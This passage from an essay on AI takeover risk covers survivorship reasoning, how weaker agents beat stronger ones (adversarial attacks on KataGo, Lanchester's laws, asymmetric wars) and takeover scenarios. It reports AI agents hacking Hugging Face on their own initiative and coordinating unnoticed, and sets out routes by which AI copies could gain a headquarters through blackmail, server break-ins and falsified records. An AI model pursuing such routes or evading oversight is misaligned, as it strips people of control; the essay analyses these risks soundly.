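Thomas answers that this leaves out an important piece of evidence, the existence of the survivors. If eruptions were that common and deadly, life would almost certainly have ended long ago. Its survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels out the correction.

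We can check this by comparing two hypotheses. Suppose that survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which life survived. If the true chance of an eruption is 1/11, the probability of this history is

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1

If the true chance is one half, the probability is

11 × (1/2) × (1/2)¹⁰ × 0.1

The factor of 0.1, the chance of surviving the eruption, appears in both expressions and cancels when we compare them. The observed history is about 72 times more probable if the chance of an eruption is 1/11, so the survivors should trust their record after all. They are like someone who tosses a coin 11 times, sees one head and concludes that the coin is probably biased towards tails.

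Thomas also considers the case in which every eruption is fatal, which is closer to a machine that kills everyone. He compares it to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times in a row, after which we should conclude that heads is very unlikely, though its true chance may be slightly above zero. He thinks this holds even though we could not have seen a fatal eruption. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance and could have seen one. She has the same evidence about eruptions as the people on Earth, so they should all reach the same estimate.

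Toby Crisford had already argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that the simple estimate is probably fine, though he allowed that he might be missing something, since many intelligent people disagreed with him. Thomas admits that one step in his own argument is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about how we should assign probabilities before we know who we are or how many other people exist. His reply seems convincing to me for ordinary purposes, because if survivors could learn nothing from their survival, we also could not conclude that the air is safe to breathe.

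The outcome of this debate has limited bearing on machine takeovers. If a takeover left people alive, those who had lost power would presumably know about it, so the shadow could conceal only takeovers that killed everyone. If Thomas is right, the record shows that such events were unlikely with the machines that existed at the time, which nobody in the main dispute denies. That result extends to later machines only if the risk has stayed the same, just as a survivor of 11 quiet periods can expect a similar twelfth only if the volcano has not changed.

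### What the incidents of 2026 change

Many people who accept the argument from absence also accept a stronger claim, that no machine acts against its instructions unless a person makes it or something breaks. The attack on Hugging Face refutes the stronger claim on any ordinary reading, but the argument's premise that no machine has taken over is still true.

The attack also shows how an argument from absence can fail. At the start of 2026, someone could have reasoned that no program was known to have broken into another company's computers on its own initiative in 70 years, so it was unlikely to happen that year. Laplace's rule would have given a probability of 1.4%. It happened in July, because companies had built agents that could do it. One example chosen afterwards does not show how often such arguments fail, and plenty of other things that people feared from computers have not happened.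 But this argument failed for the reason given in the capability objection.

Sceptics in the forecasting study had asked for real-life examples, and said demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would be among the most informative evidence. Participants considered whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it had shown "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking that the system undertook by itself. OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model within two weeks of the attack, which arguably meets the description if a halt counts as disabling.

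It is less clear how much this should change anyone's view. On a related question, whether a model could deceive human experts for a sustained period, the sceptic whose answers Rosenberg and colleagues treat as typical would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.20% to 0.22% if the answer were yes. Someone can want examples and still think any single example is a small part of the case.

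The disagreement is about how much more likely incidents like the one in July are in a risky world than in a safe one. Suppose they had a 90% chance of happening by now in a risky world and a 60% chance in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a 10% probability that our world is risky then rises to about 14%. Someone who thinks badly supervised agents would have done the same in either world should leave the probability at 10%. A large increase would be justified only if such incidents were rare in worlds where people keep control, and there is little evidence for that, since people did regain control in July.

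That outcome partly answers two questions Shermer quoted from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman: wouldn't people notice a takeover happening, and wouldn't they then turn the computers off? OpenAI's staff did stop their agents, but they were slow to notice what the agents were doing.

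## When do weaker agents beat stronger ones?

A weaker agent can beat a stronger one if it finds a flaw to exploit, has greater numbers, has more at stake, needs less to win, or can keep trying after it fails. The weaker side won, or at least denied the stronger one a victory, in more than a quarter of about 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. Upsets also happen in board games and in nature. In many upsets, the winner was weaker in one respect but stronger in another.

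### What "weaker" can mean

Capability is how well an agent achieves its aims across a stated range of tasks. It is only one of the things that decide a contest. Others include numbers, resources (such as money, weapons or time to think) and position, as when one army holds the only bridge. It also matters whether a contestant can try again after losing.

A weaker agent can beat a stronger one if it gets enough attempts. A burglar may know far less about locks than the locksmith who made the one on a shop door, but he can return every night, and the lock has to hold each time. If he gets in on the fortieth night, the less capable man has won, but he had 40 chances to do it.

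"Weaker" can also mislead when it describes individuals but the contest is between groups. When a crowd of conscripts overwhelms a small professional army, each conscript is weaker than each professional, but the crowd may well be the stronger force.

### One win in ten games

Chess ratings show how often a less capable player should win. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's rating rises when she does better than expected and falls when she does worse. If she is rated *D* points below her opponent, her expected score is

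1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player 400 points behind, the formula gives an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it gives 1/101, or about 1%. In a game without draws, the expected score is her chance of winning. In chess, part of it comes from draws, so she would win less often.

An underdog is much more likely to win at least one game in a long series than to win any particular game. The chance that the 400-point underdog loses ten games in a row is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, so she has a 61% chance of winning at least one. The 800-point underdog needs 70 games to have an even chance of winning at least one.

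More games help the weaker player only if she needs just one win. If she has to win most of them, a longer match favours her opponent. A player rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance of winning a single game, but only about one chance in 5,700 of winning most of 11 games.

She must also survive her losses. In a knockout tournament, she has to win the first game to win any, so her chance is 9% however many rounds there are. A thief who can try a safe's combination all night is much more likely to succeed than a bomb disposal officer choosing which wire to cut, even if each guess has the same chance of being right.

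### Three hundred against one hundred

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov in Russia independently worked out how numbers trade off against the quality of fighters. Suppose that *A* fighters face *B* fighters, that each fighter on the first side puts *a* enemies out of action per minute, and that each on the second side puts out *b*. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

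dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

aA dA = bB dB

and integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the difference between the two sides' strengths stays the same throughout the battle.

Suppose 300 ordinary fighters meet 100 who are each four times as effective. The larger side's strength is 1 × 300² = 90,000, and the smaller side's is 4 × 100² = 40,000. The difference, 50,000, is the square of the number left on the larger side when the last of the hundred has fallen, so about 224 survive. Each of the hundred would have to be nine times as effective as an ordinary fighter to make the battle even.

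A numerical advantage counts twice because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. When a hundred fight three hundred, each of the hundred takes the fire of three opponents on average, while each of the three hundred takes only a third of one opponent's fire. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz concluded from past battles that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy with twice his strength. By the square law, the smaller army's troops would have to be four times as effective to draw.

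The law assumes that every fighter can reach every enemy, aims at a particular one and switches to another as soon as that one falls. It also assumes that fighters' effectiveness stays constant and that nobody takes cover, retreats or receives reinforcements.

Changing these assumptions can reverse the result. In a narrow pass where fighters can only meet one against one, a side's strength depends on its numbers, not their square. The larger side's strength is then 300 and the smaller side's is 4 × 100 = 400, so the smaller side wins with 25 fighters left. It also wins in the open if it can catch the larger side in three separate groups of 100. By the square law, it has about 87 fighters left after the first group, 71 after the second and 50 after the third.

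A large force gets the full benefit of its numbers only if its members can act at the same time, which takes organisation, and organisation is itself a capability.

### A Go program that beats the champion and loses to amateurs

The best-documented defeat of a superhuman program by a much worse player is that of KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The winner did not rely on superior numbers. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

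Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries to defeat KataGo. The researchers could run a copy of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position, but they did not look at the numbers inside its neural network. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversaries instead trained against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as the adversaries improved.

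A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary against the corrected version. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of games.

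The result resembles rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo beats professionals, this adversary beats KataGo, and an ordinary club player can easily beat the adversary. The adversary is a poor Go player overall but excellent against KataGo.

Unlike any tournament player, the adversary could also train indefinitely against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Once it had found the flaw, others could exploit it with much less effort. Human experts studied the games and then consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

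### Three repairs and what became of them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Later versions never lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this repair would also stop an attacker who adapted to it. They retrained the old adversary against the repaired program, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose from zero to 92%. The newest KataGo version they tested, from May 2024, examined about 65,000 positions per move and still lost 56% of its games to a ring attack.

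KataGo also has an unrelated flaw that makes it needlessly give away two stones in certain positions, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and capturing the two stones lets the adversary save a group that would otherwise have died. This attack worked in 91% of games against a version from December 2023, though less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

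For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the deepest search they tried. For the third repair, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

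The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat one newly trained adversary if it had enough time to search. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

KataGo's developer explained why the flaw persists in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how they connect to other stones, so KataGo has an enormous number of situations to learn. These situations rarely come up when it plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well to them. Each adversary's training probably finds one or two of the many gaps and searches no further.

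Nobody seems to have published a test of any KataGo version newer than May 2024, so it is unclear whether the current one has the same weakness. The latest major release supports transformers, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect that alone to fix the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might fix it.

### Chess without a queen

In chess, programmers have tested how a more capable player does with fewer pieces. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has special versions that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, the most powerful piece. Starting without a queen is hopeless against perfect play, but human opponents make mistakes, which gives the program a chance.

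When Leela Chess Zero plays without its queen, its games against strong players are close. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) discusses 33 games in which the grandmaster Nikita Petrov had one minute for all his moves. He won nine, drew 12 and lost 12. A few days later Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), won a five-game match 3–2 with five minutes a game plus three seconds a move, according to a post quoted by Restrepo (2025) in the same discussion. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games, according to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025).

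In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a version of its program that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. The winner had to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters, with three minutes per player plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, outscored the program, by 20 points to 14, after losing on his first day.

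A post in the computer chess forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* offers a plausible explanation. It says the program chooses the trickiest move instead of the objectively strongest one and avoids exchanging pieces. Each exchange would simplify the position and make the human's extra material easier to use. Beating the queen-for-knight version took more than 70 moves on average, which gives the human many chances to make a mistake.

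Humans do better against a handicapped program when they have more time. In Jerusalem, players with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against a version without a rook. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a score of 71%. By the Elo formula, an opponent with all its pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to score that well. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a version with the same handicap had a performance rating of 2909. Kaufman, who runs the programs and wrote both reports for the project, puts the difference between fast and slow play at about 600 points. The comparison is rough, because the opponents were different and many of the Jerusalem players were improving teenagers whose ratings probably understated their strength.

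Even with 90 minutes, players had to play very accurately to win. Nobody beat the rook-odds version with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92%.

Capability can make up for a large shortage of resources, but how large depends on the opponent and how much time the players have. In Go, a much smaller head start was enough for Shin Jin-seo, one of the best human players. In 2026 he reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 after starting with two extra stones, apparently without using any of the known tricks.

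### How often weak states win wars

The best-known figures on unequal wars come from *How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001). He used the Correlates of War dataset, which covers wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

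A book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives the results by period:

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Over the whole period from 1800 to 2003, the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 wars and the weaker side 28.5%.

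"Weaker" is less extreme here than it sounds. The measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a country counts as weaker if its enemy has a little over three times its population and three times its soldiers. The measure also leaves out wealth and technology, so a small state with modern weapons could count as weaker than a large, poor one.

The definition of a win is also generous to the weaker side, because Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense if a great power is supposed to win, but the weaker side did not necessarily get what it wanted.

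A war's result can also change after the war is counted. The four periods in the table contain 198 wars. According to the book, these exclude Afghanistan and Iraq, which had only recently begun, but the overall percentages match a total of 200 only if both count as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021.

### Why strong states lose

Andrew Mack's influential paper *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) attributes such defeats to a difference in what each side has at stake. A weak country that is invaded fights for survival, while the invader could lose and carry on much as before. As the war drags on, the invader's public or rival politicians grow tired of it and force the government to give up, even if its army is winning battles. Mack applied this to Vietnam, where the United States had less at stake than North Vietnam.

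Arreguín-Toft accepts that political pressure can end a war, but he doubts that a powerful state always cares less than its weaker opponent. Britain, for example, fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 because it believed the sea route to India and the empire itself depended on the region. He also points out that Mack's theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak states have won more often over time.

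His own explanation is that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to keep fighting. Guerrillas, for example, avoid pitched battles but keep inflicting losses on the occupier. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If the approaches differ, the war tends to last longer, which favours the weaker side.

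The data fit this fairly well. The stronger side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. The mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. Strong states could also win by attacking the population that guerrillas depend on. Arreguín-Toft calls this barbarism and warns that it risks opposition at home and intervention from abroad.

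He puts the power ratio in Vietnam at about 53 to 1 in favour of the United States and its allies. American forces won most of the large conventional battles, and North Vietnam responded by moving more of its effort into guerrilla war. It only had to keep fighting until the Americans left, which didn't require conquering the United States or even destroying the American army.

There are two reasons to be careful with the theory. First, the percentages Arreguín-Toft gives for each period imply only about 22 mismatched wars in two centuries, so the 63% is based on few cases. Second, the change in strategies is too small to explain most of the trend. Mismatched wars rose from about 6% of the total in the first period to 22% in the last. If the weaker side had won 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones throughout, its share of victories would have risen from about 26% to 33%, but in the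 table it rises from 12% to 51%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the spread of nationalism, the supply of modern weapons or support from rival superpowers.

Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that information is missing for many colonial and civil wars, and that his statistics show a correlation, not a cause. The sample is also affected by selection, because weak states that expect to be crushed often give in without fighting, and their surrenders never enter a dataset of wars. The 28.5% success rate among those that fought therefore does not mean that a weak state has a 28.5% chance of winning if it chooses to fight.

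Other research finds that strength usually decides the result. The data summary for *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) concludes that relative military capability predicts victory in wars between states better than wealth or democracy does. This is compatible with Arreguín-Toft's figures, in which the stronger side won most of the time. His collection also includes colonial wars and fights against rebels, where the weaker side can more easily avoid a decisive battle.

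### Rabbits, foxes and a beetle that eats frogs

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described the "life-dinner principle" in *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979). A fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner and can still have cubs, but a rabbit that is caught loses its life and will have no more young. Natural selection therefore favors speed more strongly in rabbits than in foxes, which should give rabbits an advantage in the race over many generations.

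The principle resembles Mack's argument, in which a great power tires of a war and decides to stop, but it doesn't require the fox to decide anything. The difference between foxes and rabbits comes from which animals leave descendants. Foxes can still be better equipped in other ways, so the principle doesn't mean that rabbits usually escape.

Sometimes the usual prey eats the predator. Frogs and toads eat many kinds of beetle, but *An Unprecedented Role Reversal* describes ground beetles of the genus *Epomis* whose larvae lure and feed on larger amphibians. The larvae eat nothing else, and their double-hooked jaws grip the victim's skin firmly.

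Adult *Epomis* beetles have a more varied diet but also attack amphibians. *Predation of amphibians by carabid beetles of the genus Epomis* (Wizen and Gasith, 2011) reports three cases in the wild in Israel of adults eating young amphibians that had recently changed from tadpoles. Laboratory experiments confirmed that both local species could do this.

Frogs have not evolved to leave such larvae alone, although approaching the wrong one is fatal and the life-dinner principle seems to predict that they would. A likely reason is that most small, moving creatures a frog meets are safe to eat, and a frog that refused them all would starve. The larva, by contrast, eats only amphibians, so it depends on this contest for every meal and selection for winning it is strong.

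KataGo's blind spot may have a similar origin. Rings of stones were rare in its training, as dangerous larvae probably are in a frog's life. A habit that nearly always works can survive even if it occasionally leads to disaster, so a generally weaker opponent can win by specialising in the cases where the habit fails.

### What the weaker side needs

The five advantages work in different ways, and the stronger side can counter each of them:

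| Advantage | How it helps | What can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| An exploitable flaw | The weaker side avoids a contest of general skill | A repair, or more time for the stronger side to think |
| Numbers | Many can attack at once and spread the enemy's fire | A narrow front, or poor coordination |
| Higher stakes | The weaker side accepts costs that the stronger one will not | A stronger side that is also fighting for survival |
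| A narrower aim | Holding out or escaping can count as winning | A stronger side that can prevent even that |
| Repeated attempts | Small chances add up | A fatal first loss, or an opponent that learns |

A weaker agent often needs more than one advantage to win. KataGo's flaw would have been of little use to an adversary that could play it only once, because finding the flaw took many games. North Vietnam had more at stake than the United States, but it would probably still have lost if it had needed to occupy Washington to win. Computer worms multiplied easily by copying themselves, but many of the copies overloaded the same networks and interfered with each other.

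Higher stakes are the least dependable of the five. They help only if the stronger side can give up and is willing to. A determined player rated 400 points below the opponent still has to find better moves, and an army that refuses to surrender can still run out of soldiers.

Repeated attempts help much less if the opponent learns from them. The underdog has a 61% chance of winning at least one game in ten if her chance stays at 9% in every game. But if the stronger player studies each game and halves the underdog's chance each time, from 9% to 4.5%, then 2.3%, and so on, her chance of ever winning a game is only about 17%, no matter how many she plays.

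## What do these cases imply for a conflict between people and machines?

Machines no more capable than people could in principle win a conflict through numbers, but only if they cooperated and ran on hardware that people could not switch off. Fewer would be enough if they were much more capable than people. People keep authority over companies and states that can do far more than any individual, but mostly by relying on other powerful organisations. Writers on both sides also draw comparisons with chimpanzees, child kings and Spanish conquerors. Each comparison works only if a particular feature of the earlier case also holds for AI, and usually it holds only in part.

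### Three hundred million remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that machines would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He leaves motive aside and supposes that people keep building AI systems that plan about as well as humans and cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks those systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. A company that has just trained one already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

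His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He assumes that training the first human-level system, in about 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing that went into training would run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 317 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could spend the next year running 317 million copies at once. If it took only three months, the computers must be four times as powerful, and they could run about 1.3 billion.

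Karnofsky's estimate is "several hundred million" copies, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Raising and educating a person takes about 20 years, but a company with spare computers could start another copy in the time it takes to load the file.

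The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs to run. Karnofsky assumes about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and if her estimate were right, the same computers would run only 32 million copies. He points out that using her central figures throughout would give a higher total, because training would take more computing too, but the first such system would then arrive later.

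Karnofsky also compares the copies with the US armed forces, which they would outnumber by more than 100 to one. This is misleading, since each copy could do only what a person can do remotely from a computer. In his better comparison, a huge population of skilled people on another planet tries to bring down our civilization using only the internet. But this carries over to AI only if the copies are also out of reach, and they would start out in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity.

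### Somewhere safe to run

Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. His AI systems therefore need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers without interference. He suggests several ways they might get one:

- They pay, persuade or blackmail people into renting servers and buying property for them.
- They break into a company's servers and falsify the records, so that the company believes its machines are busy with profitable work.
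- They defend a piece of territory with drones or other weapons they already operate, or make a deal with a government.

A headquarters could start with just one per cent of the computers in the example, which would run about 3 million copies. But the site would still need electricity and someone to replace failed parts. Until robots could do that work, the copies would depend on people who might grow suspicious or stop turning up. This dependence helps people only if they know which machines to switch off.

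Karnofsky also doesn't think it would be safe to keep human-level AI scarce. He describes that situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Most of the world's computers would be free for other uses, and a single AI system that escaped could copy itself onto rented servers with little competition.

The copies would also have to cooperate, which Karnofsky mostly assumes. The way OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 makes that assumption less far-fetched than it was in 2022. But most of those agents ran on the same model, and models from rival companies might have less reason to trust each other.

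A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If each of 317 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan in a given year, about 317 copies would be expected to reveal it that year. Copies of a single model might avoid this by all choosing to keep the secret, but then if one revealed it, many of the others probably would too.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. For the comparison to hold, the AI systems would have to recognise a shared opportunity before people noticed them preparing. OpenAI took 12 days to identify its own agents, which suggests that a company could miss the preparations. But OpenAI stopped those agents soon after it understood what they were doing, and a headquarters would have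 to survive a similar attempt to stop it.

In *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus doubts that the human helpers would be much use. He points to Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers and relied on informants and spies who told him what he wanted to hear. A machine without a body would depend on others just as heavily, and its helpers could cheat it, misunderstand it or feed it false data. Elkus does not claim that this rules out a takeover. Human defenders would have the same trouble with each other, and a machine that needed only a few servers could keep running after losing most of its helpers.

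Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that AI systems will probably not receive wages. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.) If the owners collect what the systems earn, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would make their owners rich but have no money of their own. The copies would have to steal the money or hide it, so the argument again depends on whether people would notice.

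### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, worries about machines that are smarter than people. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he told a conference in Las Vegas in 2025 that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He expects smart AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and he doesn't think people could keep them submissive by force. He would rather build something like maternal instincts into them.

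A year later, after the summer's break-ins, he told CNN that people will not keep control of machines "in the simple way of just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He added that a defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he says that people would not get a second chance after a takeover.

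Not everyone accepts Hinton's starting point. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who appeared with him in 2026, objected to "fear-mongering" and called AI a powerful tool that can do harm if people use it badly. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* cites the researcher Tim Dettmers, who thinks physical limits on computing may slow progress before anyone reaches superintelligence.

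Hinton also goes too far in claiming that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Elected politicians give orders to generals and physicists who may be much cleverer than they are. His claim is more plausible for very large gaps in intelligence, like the one between a mother and a newborn.

But a baby doesn't control its mother the way an operator controls a machine. It can get her to feed it, but she decides where they live and puts it to bed even when it screams. The comparison concerns whether a stronger party will look after a weaker one, and people in the baby's position would have given up most of their authority.

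For the case of mother and child to apply to machines, an AI would need a lasting concern for people like a mother's for her child. Evolution produced that concern over millions of years, and AI developers have no comparable method. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* accepts that giving AI this instinct may not be a terrible idea, but warns that engineers are very far from achieving it with precision. Hinton was still recommending the idea in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that no reliable method exists for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

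### Chimpanzees, gnats and the atomic bomb

People are physically weaker than chimpanzees but decide where chimpanzees may live. The educational website AISafety.info attributes this to intelligence, which it defines broadly as whatever goes into making effective decisions. It argues that people would win a war against the world's chimpanzees even if the numbers were equal, and that a superintelligent AI could defeat people for similar reasons. Predicting that the AI would win doesn't require knowing how, just as a beginner playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can expect to lose without being able to predict his moves.

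Grace thinks this misidentifies what made people powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because earlier generations passed on what they had learned, and because billions of people now trade and work together. On this view, there is no reason to expect an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to produce better technology than a whole society does. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

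She adds that intelligence often doesn't bring control. Elephants do not rule gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The gnat example is weak because elephants have no use for most of what gnats want. Mensa is a better example because its members compete with everyone else for money and influence, but the cleverest people are much closer in intelligence to the average person than people are to chimpanzees.

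People beat chimpanzees with guns, maps and organised armies, none of which one person could have invented alone. So on Grace's main point, the chimpanzee analogy carries over to an AI system only if it has access to a large stock of knowledge and can coordinate. AI probably meets both conditions, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from what humanity has recorded and at coordinating. Her objection works well against the scenario of a lone genius machine that takes over in a week, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of copies.

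The analogy is also weak because chimpanzees did not make people. AI developers choose how their models are trained, test them before release and control the electricity they run on. As long as people keep these powers, they have advantages that chimpanzees never had over us.

### States and corporations

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, presents states and large corporations as a direct counterexample to Hinton. They have skills and knowledge that no individual could match, and a state can do enormous damage by starting a war. Yet people have mostly managed to guide these organisations to their own benefit.

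Grace uses corporations to test the whole argument for catastrophe. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goal, and some companies are far more capable than any person. If these facts were enough reason to expect disaster from AI, we should expect it from companies too, but few people think companies are about to end civilization. Grace allows that companies may be safer because they consist of people, or because they are not very smart or consistent. But then anyone making the argument about AI has to show that AI differs from companies in these ways.

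Companies are manageable because they have to persuade their employees to carry out their plans, and employees can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. That check would weaken if AI systems replaced the employees, so it carries over to a conflict with machines only while people still do enough of the important work.

The second feature is the presence of rivals. Bowkis admits that people have controlled states and corporations only by influencing an organisation of similar power, such as the European Union when it regulates social media companies. The East India Company started as a trading firm and came to govern much of India with its own army. The people it ruled had little power to stop it, but the British government had enough, and took over the company's territories in 1858.

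For AI, this suggests using some capable systems to check others. Bowkis describes a method called debate, in which two models of similar ability argue opposite sides before a human judge. Its supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one. But the judge may not be able to follow the argument. The two models could also cooperate to deceive her, since after July 2026 nobody can assume that AI agents will act as rivals.

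### A twelve-year-old king and his ministers

Economists have studied a smaller version of the same problem for decades. They call the person who delegates a job the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The agent, who might be a minister or an estate agent, usually knows more about what he is doing than the principal does, so he can slack off or take a little extra. Economists call this gain an agency rent.

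In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this research gives little reason to fear more capable agents. He points out that the standard models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old ruler who needs help to run a kingdom, and doubts that the child would do better with stupid ministers. If a minister produces 100 gold coins a year and keeps ten, the ruler gets 90. A minister who is twice as able and still keeps a tenth produces 200 and leaves the ruler 180.

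English history has an example for each side. Henry III became king in 1216, when he was nine, and his regent William Marshal, one of the ablest soldiers of the age, saved his throne from rebels and a French invasion. Edward V became king in 1483, when he was twelve. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne for himself, and nobody knows for certain what happened to the boy. In the arithmetic above, an able minister is worth having because he keeps only a tenth, but Richard was in a position to take everything.

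Stuart Armstrong makes this objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He writes that agents betray their principals "when they can get away with it", so Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions that can detect and punish betrayal. The dispute is over whether courts and police could do that with powerful AI.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, went through the research and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They don't describe how they searched, so they may have missed some, but economists have clearly spent little time on the case that matters most here. Carlier and Davidson also found these problems with applying the existing models to AI:

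- Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This excludes the fear that an AI system will do something nobody thought of.
- Most assume that a court will enforce the contract.
- The results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another.
- A rent covers only what the agent gains from the job. If he spends it on a gun and later shoots the principal, the shooting is not part of the rent.

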